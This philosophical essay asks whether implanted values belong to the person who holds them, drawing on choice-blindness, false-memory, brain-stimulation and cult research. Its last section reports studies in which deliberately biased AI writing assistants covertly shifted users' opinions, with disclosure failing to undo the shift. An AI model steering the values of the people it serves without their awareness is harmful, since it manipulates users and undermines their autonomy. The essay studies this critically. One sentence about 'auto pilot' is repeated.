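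Hubin objects that learning facts can end a desire without discrediting it. A man might no longer want to spend his life with someone if he learned every thought she has ever had, and he might lose his appetite for tripe if he reflected vividly on where it comes from. He would still have a reason to marry her and to order the tripe. If Beth lost her desire to write only because she was squeamish about the brainwashers, we would learn little about whether she should write. Hubin thinks the proper test is whether a desire should survive the facts.

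The test is also too easy to pass. Brandt accepted that some desires are learned so firmly at an early age that nothing can extinguish them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett points out that, on this view, a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers may have a rational desire to overeat. Skilled brainwashers could likewise make Beth's desire rational by making it impossible to remove. Sennett suggests calling desires "rational" only if the facts would create or strengthen them, and "non-rational" if the facts would leave them unchanged. "Non-rational" better describes a very stubborn implanted desire, but the label doesn't settle whether Beth should act on it.

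Brandt's test can also generate desires that a person lacks. Vividly imagining skydiving, for example, might make someone want to do it. Hubin denies that this gives her a reason to skydive now. On his view, Beth's lost wish for long dinners would give her no reason to accept invitations, even if thinking about the facts would revive it. Someone who thinks Beth's old life still gives her reasons to act needs to look for reasons of another kind.

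### Resentment, old commitments and promises

Beth has good grounds to resent the dean, which gives her a reason to file a complaint and perhaps to stop working for him. It is not obviously a reason to stop doing philosophy, since she resents his conduct rather than the work. But her long hours are what he paid for, and she may not want him to profit from them. In that case, she could move to another college and take her manuscript with her. If she instead gave up work she loved purely to frustrate him, she would still be arranging her life around his wishes.

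Before the implantation, Beth had decided, after years of thought, that she wanted a balanced life. That decision does not bind her forever, but she never changed her mind about it in the ordinary sense, because she stopped acting on her reasons without first finding fault with them. It therefore seems reasonable for her to reconsider the decision, without assuming that she must reach the same answer. Someone whose enthusiasm simply cooled over the years has less reason to do this.

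Promises don't depend on what Beth now cares about. If she promised last January to help a friend move in June, the friend could hold her to it even while Beth thought her friendships had gone stale. Learning of the implantation matters more if the friend released Beth from the promise because she thought they had grown apart. Beth had given her that false explanation in good faith, and now has a reason to tell her the truth and offer to help after all. Beth may also owe explanations to people she had promised nothing.

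A case from Matheson's work on self-manipulation supports the idea that obligations can outlast a change of character. Tracy, a nasty young neuroscientist, builds a machine that will make her kill her rival George in fifty years, then erases her memory of it. She gradually becomes kind, falls in love with George and marries him. When she is 75, the machine gives her an irresistible desire to kill him, and she does. Matheson argues that resentment toward the older Tracy would not be fitting, because her character no longer has anything in common with her younger self's. But she still has duties of repair for what her younger self did.

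Matheson also considers how Tracy would feel if she found out that she had built the machine herself. He thinks she would be shocked, but would feel no more ownership of the killing than if a stranger had manipulated her. If he is right, a person can owe something because of a past self she no longer recognizes as herself. Beth's old promises can then count even if her old self feels unfamiliar, so it matters less that the brainwashers erased the feelings behind them.

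### What may happen to the value

After Beth reads the invoice, her devotion may lapse, survive as an end, or survive only as an urge she disowns. Sally faces the same possibilities if we change her story so that she reads a note from the psychologists at noon, before going to George's house.

If the devotion lapses, the values that competed with it do not automatically return, because the brainwashers erased them. Beth may have free time and no particular wish to fill it, but she can remember what she once enjoyed and try it again. Similarly, Sally may stop wanting to kill George without caring what happens to him. She would be less dangerous, but not yet kind. Beth should also be careful that disgust at the brainwashing does not drive out her old, moderate interest in philosophy, which nobody implanted.

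Beth need not be making a mistake if she keeps philosophy as her end. She can take the invoice seriously, become somewhat less sure that philosophy matters more than everything else, and still think that it makes a good life. She might keep her mornings for the manuscript and start going to dinner again. Sally can't defend her end in this way. George's life gave her a decisive reason not to kill him even before she read the note, whether or not she could appreciate that reason. The note gives her a further reason to distrust her impression that nothing counts against killing him.

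Talbert would blame Sally for killing George whether or not she had read the note. Under Mele's four-part principle, discovering the implantation makes no difference in itself. The note could still affect Mele's verdict if it awakened something that the psychologists had overlooked, such as a hatred of being used. The principle would then no longer excuse her, just as it would not if they had overlooked her love for her father. If only her new caution could stop her, the principle would still excuse her. That may seem too lenient, since she would know why she wanted to kill and have all afternoon to call for help.

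Beth may also decide that she should be at home and still feel pulled toward the office. Under an early condition of Mele's that Weimer reports, a person does not govern an urge's influence on her behavior if she can't resist it or can't act on it, and this inability thwarts her rational judgment about what to do. If Beth can leave at five when she judges it best, she passes this test, even though she can't make the urge go away. If she can't leave, she fails it, like the addiction researcher Alice, and has reason to get help.

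Philosophers disagree about whether a disowned urge to write gives Beth any reason to write. Frankfurt says that a disowned desire gives her none. Hubin's view implies that it gives her some, since it is still a basic desire. Hubin's answer is quite plausible for Beth, because an hour with the manuscript would please her and hurt nobody. It is much harder to accept for Sally, because it implies that her urge to kill George counts in favor of killing him, even if her other desires outweigh it. Frankfurt's view gives the better verdict if Sally has disowned the urge, but it doesn't help if she embraces it. In that case, the only grounds for criticism are her belief that killing George is good and George's own claim to his life.

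### Whether upbringing would unseat every value

If an outside cause gives Beth reason to doubt her values, childhood may seem to give everyone else reason to doubt theirs. Schoenfield describes a very religious friend who was deeply troubled that she would not have had her beliefs if she had grown up somewhere else. Most people's devotion to work, family or country depends on their upbringing in the same way, so an argument proves too much if it implies that they should all start again.

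One possible answer is that most adults have known for years that their parents influenced them, whereas Beth has only just learned about the brainwashers. Weimer holds that people can set aside evidence they have already taken into account, much as Luther did not have to rethink his position whenever someone repeated an argument for indulgences that he had already rejected. This explains why the invoice gives Beth reason to reexamine her values, but the answer applies only to people who have considered how their upbringing affected them. Many people know in a general way that it did but have never thought about it.

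Vavova's principle offers another stopping point, because it requires people to revise their beliefs only when they have independent evidence that they are unreliable. If they instead needed independent proof of their reliability, they would end up doubting everything, since a skeptic can always question the proof too. An ordinary childhood often provides no evidence of unreliability, but sometimes does. Vavova thinks Cohen probably should have become less confident, because he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good and knew that they led their students to opposite conclusions. Children of equally thoughtful families also grow up with incompatible priorities. If only one set of priorities can be right, they all have some reason to be modest about their own, though such modesty falls far short of giving up what they value.

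Schoenfield's distinction between early and late influences is less useful here. It suggests that beliefs formed in childhood are likely to fit with the rest of a person's outlook, but a bad influence can also start early. In Sripada's experiment, Dr. Z instills hatred in Bill from infancy, and that hatred may fit with everything else Bill thinks. On learning about Dr. Z, Bill would have at least as much reason to question the hatred as if he had acquired it at thirty.

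The most promising stopping point is whether the process tends at all to lead people to good values. Parents usually pass on values that they have lived by and believe will be good for the child. They are often wrong, but the child can later compare their views with other people's. The dean selected values for productivity, and values produced by a storm are not selected at all. The manipulator's purposes therefore matter as evidence of whether the value is good, even if they make little difference to whether it is Beth's own. If a wise friend had secretly changed her for her own good, she would have better reason to trust the result, and perhaps more reason to feel betrayed.

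This doesn't draw a sharp line between brainwashing and upbringing. A father who needed unpaid help, and so taught his daughter that nothing mattered more than the family business, was acting rather like the dean. If she learns of his motive at forty, she has a reason to reconsider, and that seems the right result.

This answer does not remove a problem raised by Kahane, who argues that people can't consistently use evolutionary origins to attack only the values they dislike, because the same kind of argument, applied more broadly, would threaten all evaluative beliefs. Anyone who thinks that value is objective and that the invoice undermines Beth's belief has to explain why natural selection, which favored reproduction rather than moral insight, doesn't undermine everyone's evaluative beliefs. Vavova's principle provides only part of an explanation. Beth doubts only one ranking and can still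 rely on her other evaluative beliefs, whereas if all such beliefs were in doubt at once, nobody would have any left to use in judging which are mistaken.

### How an implanted value could become hers

Alice developed her craving autonomously but later ceased to possess it autonomously. Beth's case raises the opposite possibility, that she could come to possess her devotion autonomously even though she had no say in how it began.

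Richard Arneson, whose view Weimer discusses, requires an autonomous person to remain disposed to review her plan of life if disturbing or unexpected evidence turns up. She may decide for herself how much evidence should trigger a review, as long as she would reconsider that decision if something called it into question. Weimer thinks this gives her too much discretion. Suppose Alice resolves to rethink her addiction only if her husband asks her to. Evidence that the drug is more dangerous than she thought is not evidence that her husband is a bad judge, so she could ignore it and still meet Arneson's condition. Weimer prefers to ask directly whether the evidence calls for a review of the craving.

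Weimer's own condition, which he applied to Luther, requires that a person be able to recognize when new information calls for reconsidering a value and to act on her conclusion. It allows her to run on what he calls "auto pilot" between reviews, even for years.

She doesn't have to keep questioning herself. Between reviews she can run on what Weimer calls "auto pilot", even for years.

Beth may meet this condition in December, and may have met it all along. Weimer recognizes that a brainwashed person could meet it, so he treats it as necessary but not sufficient, and assumes that the value must also have developed autonomously. On a strict reading, Beth's devotion can never become her own, because nothing she does now will change how it began.

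That seems too strict. A pianist who hated his teacher's methods, like the one Christman imagines, may decide as an adult that he wants to play, and it would be strange to tell him at fifty that the music still isn't his. A historical theorist can allow for this by saying that a value may develop more than once. Last spring Beth was devoted to philosophy only because of the brainwashers. If she reviews that devotion and keeps it because of what she finds, it has a new source that includes her own capacities. Mele's 1995 account is less demanding, since its objection no longer applies once she is able to shed the value.

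The review must be able to change the outcome. Beth might take the spring off, see her friends, sing in the choir again, and limit herself to an hour of philosophy a day. Her return to the office in September is informative only if she would have given up the long hours had the spring gone differently. Even a real trial doesn't fully settle which standpoint she should judge from, since implanted enthusiasm may affect how much she enjoys each activity. But it gives her new experiences to judge by, and some of them may surprise her.

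Matheson's account treats ownership as coherence, so time could help Beth in a different way. She can no longer explain her devotion by saying that her old life went stale. But after ten years, she may have a true story that makes sense of her devotion and includes the brainwashing, the spring she spent away and her decision to return.

Once Beth has decided to keep the value, she might be tempted by a quicker method, hiring the same brainwashers to make it permanent. Because she arranged this herself, Mele's exception for self-chosen bypassing might apply. But if the treatment left her unable to reconsider the value when new evidence warranted it, she would fail Weimer's condition from then on. Tracy's case adds a further doubt, because in thirty years Beth may be very different from the woman who signed the contract, and an arrangement made by someone so unlike her may do little to make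 the value hers.

### Putting the old values back

The following night, the psychologists restore Sally's old values while she sleeps, without asking her permission, so by any ordinary standard they have manipulated her a second time. Yet the kindness she wakes up with does not seem foreign to her.

Mele's 1995 account can explain this because it makes an exception for values that a person's earlier attitudes would support. Sally's earlier attitudes supported kindness, and she had developed them herself. Manipulation can therefore restore a value that is the person's own.

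It doesn't follow that anyone may restore Beth's old priorities without her consent. She is a competent adult who can read the invoice and say what she wants, and restoring her priorities at her request would be neither covert nor uninvited. If she refuses, restoring them would override her judgment much as the dean did. It would be even harder to justify if she has spent ten years examining her devotion and building a life around it, because it might then erase a value that had become her own.

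Gratitude is poor evidence that a manipulation was justified, because almost any thorough manipulation can produce it. She would probably thank them for restoring her values, since those values would approve of the change, but she was also glad of her new life after the original brainwashing. They therefore couldn't defend themselves by predicting that she would thank them.

The case for restoring Sally without her consent is stronger, because she is about to kill George. But that reason concerns George's safety more than her ownership of her values, and locking her in her house for the afternoon would also protect him. Her ownership matters when we ask what to do once he is safe. She worked for years to become kind, and the psychologists destroyed the character she had built. It is reasonable to think she has a claim to get it back, even if she can't currently see any reason to want it.

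The story of Chuck shows that people are not always entitled to have their self-made values restored. Chuck had made himself ruthless, just as Sally had made herself kind, and manipulators then made him kind overnight. Nobody should turn him back into a killer, because he would be a danger to others, and having made himself cruel gives him no right to be cruel again. People who want to restore Sally but leave Chuck as he is are therefore relying largely on a judgment about which values are good.

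Chuck's reasons also differ from Sally's. If he learns what happened to him, he has reason to wonder whether his new belief that other people matter came from a reliable process. But he can find plenty of independent support for it, beginning with the people he used to hurt. His new values may not be entirely foreign to him, since on Mele's account his early guilt about torturing animals would arguably support his identifying with kindness. He has good reason to keep the change, and he could make it more fully his own by thinking through why cruelty is wrong. If Matheson is right that duties of repair survive a change of character, Chuck may still owe something to anyone he harmed before the manipulation.

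## How people respond when they learn a desire or attitude was induced

Researchers can't ethically do to anyone what the dean did to Beth, so the evidence about how people respond to such a discovery comes from milder changes. Psychologists have altered people's opinions, tastes and self-assessments and later told them the truth, and former cult members have described what their groups did to them. Few of these changes affect the goals around which a person organizes her life. The evidence also shows only how people react, not what they have reason to do.

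### Swapped answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to get people to defend the opposite of moral opinions they had just given. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

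Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Fifty-three percent argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, clearly enough that three raters who didn't know the original answer all agreed on which side they were taking. Strong opinions gave only limited protection, since participants missed about a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an end of the scale.

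Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness". At the end of the experiment, Hall and colleagues showed participants how the trick worked, and those who had missed a reversal seemed surprised and curious. But the researchers did not ask anyone to rate the statements again, so we don't know whether people went back to their first opinion or kept the one they had just defended. The researchers thought the new opinions might have lasted if they had not revealed the trick.

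Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed telling participants that their answers had been altered. In two experiments, 140 and 232 people used a tablet to mark their views on Swedish political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet secretly moved two of their marks to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read their answers back, while the other half also explained them. Everyone rated the issues again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

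Participants corrected about half of the answers the tablet had altered and accepted the rest. A week later, 41 percent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were still on the opposite side from the original, compared with 12 and 17 percent of unaltered answers. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people were more likely to accept changes to opinions they had been unsure about. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, the average shift after a week exceeded that of unaltered answers by about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

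Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the new opinions. Among accepted answers, opinions had shifted after a week by about 20 points in people who had explained the answers and 10 in people who had only read them aloud. But participants determined which answers this comparison included by correcting some and not others. Across all the altered answers, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in either experiment, so the evidence that giving reasons matters is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted.

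Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick only after the last survey, so their experiments don't show whether the new opinions would last after disclosure. They think people infer their own attitudes partly from what they believe they have said before, which suggests that disclosure would undo part of the shift in opinion. A participant who learns that the tablet moved her mark loses that evidence, but she still has the arguments she came up with to defend it, and some of them may be good. Similarly, Beth has spent a year telling herself and others why philosophy deserves her evenings, and the invoice doesn't show that any of those reasons is wrong.

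One small experiment did measure preferences again after disclosure. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, showed 32 people in Singapore pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. For some pairs, participants then had to explain their choice while looking at the chosen face, but in half of these cases the computer showed the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 17 percent of the swaps as they happened. Later that day they rated every face, and the experimenters then told them about the swaps. Twenty-five participants rated the faces again online, on average 16 days later.

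The table gives the difference in rated attractiveness between the face a participant had chosen and the one she had rejected, in standard deviations.

| What the participant did after choosing | Same day, before disclosure | About two weeks after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained her choice while looking at the face she had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained her choice while looking at the face she had rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

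On the first day, the swap had narrowed participants' preference for the face they had really chosen. Two weeks later, this effect had disappeared. The experiment can't show whether the disclosure caused this, because it had no comparison group that wasn't told about the swap. The middle row also suggests that the passage of time explains much of the change. Explaining a genuine choice had made people prefer that face more strongly, and this effect disappeared too, although the disclosure gave them no reason to discount it.

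### Impressions that survive a correction

In older research, psychologists measured participants' beliefs after telling them they had been deceived. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, an unfamiliar task that required them to tell things apart. They told each participant that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had fixed her result in advance, at random. Both the participants and observers who had watched the task and the explanation still judged the participants' ability partly by the false result.

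Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller explanation, which they called "process" debriefing. They told participants that the score was false and discussed how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it has gone. This generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

Explanations may help such impressions persist, as they seemed to with the altered political opinions. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants wrote an explanation of the supposed connection. The researchers then revealed that they had invented both cases. Participants' beliefs could persist even then, and the results suggested that having thought of an explanation was part of the reason. Someone who has worked out why bold people would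 be good at rescuing others can still find the idea plausible without the two cases.

The difficulty also arises in other experiments. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that most early studies found that standard debriefing generally could not fully correct for several kinds of manipulation. Later researchers have therefore tested other methods, such as showing participants how the false feedback was produced or giving them a longer, more personal debriefing.

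The invoice is closer to a standard debriefing than to the fuller kind. Beth learns from it that the dean paid for her new ranking of values, but not how that ranking now affects what she notices and which arguments convince her. If she reads it and still feels just as sure that philosophy comes first, the research gives her reason not to trust that feeling very much. She might do better if a psychologist explained how beliefs outlast their evidence.

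But the comparison fits Beth's belief that philosophy comes first better than it fits her desire to do philosophy. Anyone who still relied on the false score was making a mistake. If Beth still wants to do philosophy after seeing the invoice, that alone doesn't show that she has failed to accept that the desire was induced.

### A planted memory that does some good

Other psychologists have changed people's tastes by giving them false beliefs about their childhoods. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children, then studied their behavior for up to four months. A significant minority came to believe the story after first denying it. In similar research, people who came to believe that spoiled peach yogurt had made them sick in childhood ate less peach yogurt in a taste test a week later.

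In *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016) asked people to imagine learning that a therapist had planted false memories in them, whereas in the surveys about characters like Bill, people judge someone else. In the study's story, the reader is dangerously overweight and goes to a therapist, who talks with her about her childhood memories of food. Her diet improves and she begins to lose weight. Months after the treatment ends, the therapist contacts her and reveals that some of those memories are false and that he planted them deliberately. Depending on the version, she remembers either loving vegetables such as asparagus or being sick after eating foods like ice cream.

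In one study, 758 adults in the United States and Britain rated a treatment that involved planting false memories. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), their average agreement that the treatment would be acceptable was 3.93 if it were done to them and 3.78 if it were done to other people. The average ratings for how moral and how ethical it was were 3.48 and 3.47. Opinions were sharply divided. The most common answer was the lowest possible rating, but a sizeable minority gave the highest. People were slightly more tolerant of happy false memories than of unpleasant ones. Those who said they liked to be in control of their lives did not object more than others.

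In a second study, Nash and colleagues asked another 240 people for their reasons. Thirty-seven percent worried about harmful consequences. Thirty-two percent said the good results could not justify the method, while 36 percent said they could. One participant expected to "feel manipulated" and to lose trust in the therapist. Another, who had struggled with her weight all her life, wrote that she "wouldn't be upset at all". Only 10 percent cited the lack of consent as a reason against the treatment, but 23 percent said getting consent would make it acceptable or more acceptable.

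The researchers also asked what people would think if the therapist never confessed. Twenty-three percent said this would make the treatment less acceptable. Seven percent said it would make the treatment more acceptable, some because the truth might undo the benefit or because it seemed kinder to leave the patient with her memories.

These answers are predictions about an imaginary event, and people often misjudge how they will feel. They also mostly concern the therapist's conduct, and a patient could condemn the therapist but still enjoy asparagus. The patient had also asked for help with her eating, so the therapist gave her a new way to pursue a goal she already had, whereas Beth had firmly rejected the life the dean gave her. If opinion is this divided about the patient, we would expect fewer people to welcome what happened to Beth, but the survey doesn't test that.

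### Desires that a brain implant changes

Deep brain stimulation is closer to the philosophers' stories because it acts directly on the brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to a chosen area, for example to treat Parkinson's disease. In *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, De Marco (2019) thinks this real technology can raise milder versions of the worries about manipulated agents. He notes that some critics think the literature has overstated deep brain stimulation's risks or how often side effects occur.

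Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman have proposed a way to judge the responsibility of patients whose characters change after such treatment. In their view, full responsibility for acting on a trait requires passing Christman's test, including its requirement of competence. Their example is Jane, who has devoted her life to relieving poverty. While she is under anesthesia, a surgeon secretly makes her miserly and makes her want to be miserly. If learning this would alienate her from her miserliness, she isn't fully responsible for refusing to help people.

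The surgeon could also ensure that nothing Jane learned would turn her against the trait, just as the brainwashers made one version of Beth indifferent. Sharp and Wasserman reply that this Jane could no longer repudiate her miserly actions, so she would arguably not be competent.

De Marco replies with the case of Sadie, who keeps this ability and still somewhat dislikes the idea of anyone implanting desires in her. The surgeon has only weakened this dislike, leaving it too weak to alienate her from her miserliness. Sadie passes the test, but she hardly seems more responsible than Jane. One could say that the surgeon's purpose distorts her reflection, but then the theory would give a different verdict if a natural force had made the same change. De Marco concludes that an adequate theory must also take into account whether the change bypassed her control over her own mental life.

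The dispute affects how much weight to give an actual patient's own opinion. Suppose a woman becomes a keen gambler after treatment, learns that the stimulation caused this, and says she is happy with the change. On Sharp and Wasserman's view, this is good evidence that she meets their condition. De Marco's example raises the question of whether the stimulation also made her less bothered by such changes. Her doctors could investigate this by recording before the operation how she would feel about becoming a gambler, then asking her again with the current reduced.

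But if she approved of gambling with the current on and was appalled with it off, they would still have to decide which answer to respect. This is Beth's problem of two standpoints, except that the patient can return to the earlier one and Beth only remembers hers. Because the current can be turned down, the patient also has some power to shed the desire, which matters on Mele's account, although her symptoms may return if she does.

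Jane and Sadie are fictional, and their creators stipulate how they would react. Debating their cases helps us interpret what a patient says about her changed desires, but it can't show what patients usually say.

### Looking back on a cult

Former cult members come closest to Beth in how much of their lives changed. The main example in *Unlearning Agency* (Metz 2025) is Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members expected to leave their human bodies and travel to heaven by spaceship. Several of the men had themselves castrated to get rid of sexual desire. A psychiatrist who examined the present state of mind of one man seeking the operation found little wrong and judged his wish "authentic, long-standing, and nonpsychotic".

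Metz thinks that cults like Heaven's Gate can do a kind of damage that Mele's stories leave out. Mele's Beth gets new values overnight but still sees herself as someone who can make decisions. Cult members may gradually learn not to see themselves that way. In Heaven's Gate, members had a notebook with instructions for every task, including how large to make pancakes and how to cut them. A partner accompanied them on trips outside and listened to their phone calls. They took new names and tried to speak in the same even voice. Metz calls the process a "reverse agential education" because it undoes what children learn when adults teach them to see themselves as responsible for what they do.

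The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki collected accounts from two people who had left cults. One said that the group asks you to betray yourself "so gradually that you never notice". The other recalled welcoming the brainwashing as a purge of a hated old self. Neither describes a single moment of discovery like Beth's. Zablocki notes that the speakers had never belonged to anticult groups, which removes one possible source of bias. But both had already left their cults when they spoke, and members who stayed, or who left on good terms, might describe the same treatment as religious training that they were glad to have had.

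The second account also shows why a person's consent at the time may do little to settle whether the new values are their own. This speaker wanted the change, so they might seem to fall under Mele's exception for people who arrange their own bypassing. But if the group had first taught its members to despise who they were, it partly caused their eagerness to change.

Some scholars of religion object that critics of cults are simply attacking unusual but sincere beliefs. Metz answers that the harm lies in how members acquire their beliefs, so a group could do the same damage while teaching things that are ordinary and true. He adds that we can call this a harm even if a person's good consists in getting what she wants, provided only informed or rational desires count, because nobody could rationally want to lose her ability to decide for herself. That last claim is doubtful, since a monk may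 want to give up most of his decisions and know exactly what he is asking for. Metz replies that someone who takes a vow of obedience can keep the ability to assess the order's plans. This distinguishes the monk from a member of Heaven's Gate, but it doesn't show that wanting to lose even that ability would always be irrational.

If Metz is right about the damage, telling a member how the group changed her will often not be enough. Beth can read the invoice and start deciding what to do about it, but someone who has learned to distrust all her own judgments may not feel entitled to conclude anything from such a document. Metz draws on Alexandra Stein's finding that people escape more successfully when they have some connection that is theirs and not the group's, such as a friend they secretly telephone, forbidden music, or another member they can admit their doubts to. Those who leave without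 recovering a sense of themselves often go back because they believe the cult is the only place they belong.

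## AI systems that can change what the people they serve value

A writing assistant can slightly shift a user's opinion on a public question in one sitting, usually without her noticing, whereas Heaven's Gate changed its members over years by supervising nearly everything they did. The user wanted help with an essay, and the company that supplies the software may not have meant to change her views. Some philosophers and computer scientists now ask whether the resulting values are the user's own, and which of her values anyone serving her should follow, as others asked about Beth.

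### Opinions that shift during writing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had set up to favor one side. These people were more likely than a control group to argue for that side, and they also leaned toward it when later asked for their own opinion. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reports that 10 percent of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 percent when it contradicted it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

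Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary. They later sent participants an explanation of the experiment, which 1,469 people completed in a median time of 109 seconds. Participants' comments on the study were very positive, but they don't show whether people returned to their earlier opinions.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested disclosure directly in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an older model, which the researchers had set to favor testing. On a five-point scale, these people's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the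 model favored than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, then weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants before writing that the assistant was biased, and others immediately afterward. Neither step reduced the shift in opinion. Three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

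The suggestions may have contained good arguments, but the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect, because a third group in the first experiment read the same arguments as a list before writing and changed their views less. One explanation the researchers consider is that people infer what they think from what they have written, as they may have done when a tablet secretly altered their political answers. Telling someone that the assistant was biased does not change the fact that she wrote the essay. The disclosure was also brief, more like the standard debriefing that worked poorly for Ross and colleagues than the fuller one that generally succeeded.

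Knowing about bias may help more when the persuasion is open. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment from the winter of 2025–26, found that a model was less persuasive to people with mistaken beliefs about economics when they saw it as politically biased. Someone arguing with a chatbot knows which claims come from it and can discount them, which is harder to do when a model has supplied half a sentence in the middle of her own essay.

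None of this is close to what happened to Beth. The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, and an opinion about fracking is not a goal that anyone lives for. Some evidence suggests that an AI system's influence can continue after people stop using it, but that evidence concerns judgments, not values. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors in the next task, without the system. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and changed their answer in about a third of the trials in which an AI system disagreed with them. The worry about values also assumes that many small shifts will add up.

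### Shifts that a person could not judge

Buijsman and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. They write about people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors and hiring managers, and object to accounts like Frankfurt's for taking a person's present values as given. A hiring manager who uses a résumé filter that treats some applicants unfairly may unknowingly act against her own commitment to fairness. But if she uses the filter for five years, she may come to prefer the kind of applicant it ranks highly. Her decisions will then match her values, so they will raise no problem under an account based only on that match.

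Buijsman and colleagues propose that a shift in values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it supports or undermines her practical identity, meaning the central commitments that shape how she sees the world, deliberates and acts. They offer this as one basic condition, not a complete account of authenticity.

Beth meets the condition, since she noticed the change and was wrong only about its cause. But the brainwashers had replaced many of the central commitments she would use to judge it. The hiring manager is in a better position because her work with the filter has affected only one part of her life. She may still care about fairness everywhere else, and could use that to judge how her preferences have drifted if someone showed her. The proposal therefore works better for the small shifts it is meant to address than for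 the philosophers' stories.

However, the words "in principle" make the condition easy to meet. Every participant in the writing experiments could have learned of the shift, and the researchers told some of them about the assistant's bias, but this had no effect. People must be able to act on their awareness for it to protect them.

In a 2025 commentary, Aboodi objected that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but not in their own right. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts: More than Manipulation* (2026), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez reply that an unnoticed change in values can alienate someone from her own identity, and that designers need to take this into account.

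Much depends on how broadly Aboodi can define manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is hard to find behind a social media feed. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, it may be that no employee foresaw the effect, and few people would ascribe intentions to the algorithm. Graff also discusses a looser account from Pepp and colleagues, on which influence is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people in that way. This account could cover a feed that a company has trained to produce clicks, but it would not cover a language model that reflects American values because its training text did, even though the model could shift someone's values just as far.

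Graff thinks influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. This wrong is a kind of negligence, so a company can commit it without intending to manipulate anyone. That doesn't settle whether the user's new value is her own. If a storm could have made Beth's ranking as foreign to her as the dean did, the hiring manager's new preferences don't become hers merely because nobody planned them. Aboodi's objection is stronger against the idea that every unnoticed shift does harm. People often absorb attitudes from colleagues and novels, and few would say that employers or novelists must prevent it.

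Aboodi also argues that concern about authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Buijsman and colleagues had argued nearly the reverse, that people outside those cultures are especially at risk because language models tend to follow American norms. A woman who values loyalty to her family above governing herself could still object to software that gradually weakened that loyalty, without relying on a Western ideal of autonomy.

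### Whose ratings count

A hypothetical user, Ines, has an assistant plan her free evenings. At first she rates dinner with friends at 10 and an evening of work at 2. After months of the assistant's suggestions, she rates dinner at 2 and work at 10. The assistant now has one evening to plan.

| Ratings the assistant serves | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 | 2 | A |
| Later | 2 | 10 | B |
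| Fully informed, if learning of the influence puts her off work | 7 | 4 | A |
| Fully informed, if she keeps her new taste | 3 | 9 | B |

Adding the earlier and later ratings doesn't help choose between the options, because each totals 12. The ratings also don't determine what she would think if she knew how the assistant had changed her, so the table gives two possibilities.

The philosophical positions are about ownership or responsibility, so they support an option only if we also assume that the assistant should serve values that are Ines's own. Given that assumption, Frankfurt's view supports B if she stands behind her new taste. Mele's 1995 account supports A if the suggestions bypassed her capacities and she can't shed the new taste, because her earlier ratings are the only ones she had a part in forming. If she could shed it, his objection no longer applies and B is acceptable. Christman's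 test uses the informed ratings, so it supports B if she would not feel alienated from her new taste and counts against B otherwise. Someone who thinks a manipulator matters in itself would want to know whether the company meant to change her. Pereboom's argument is about what people deserve, so it supports neither option.

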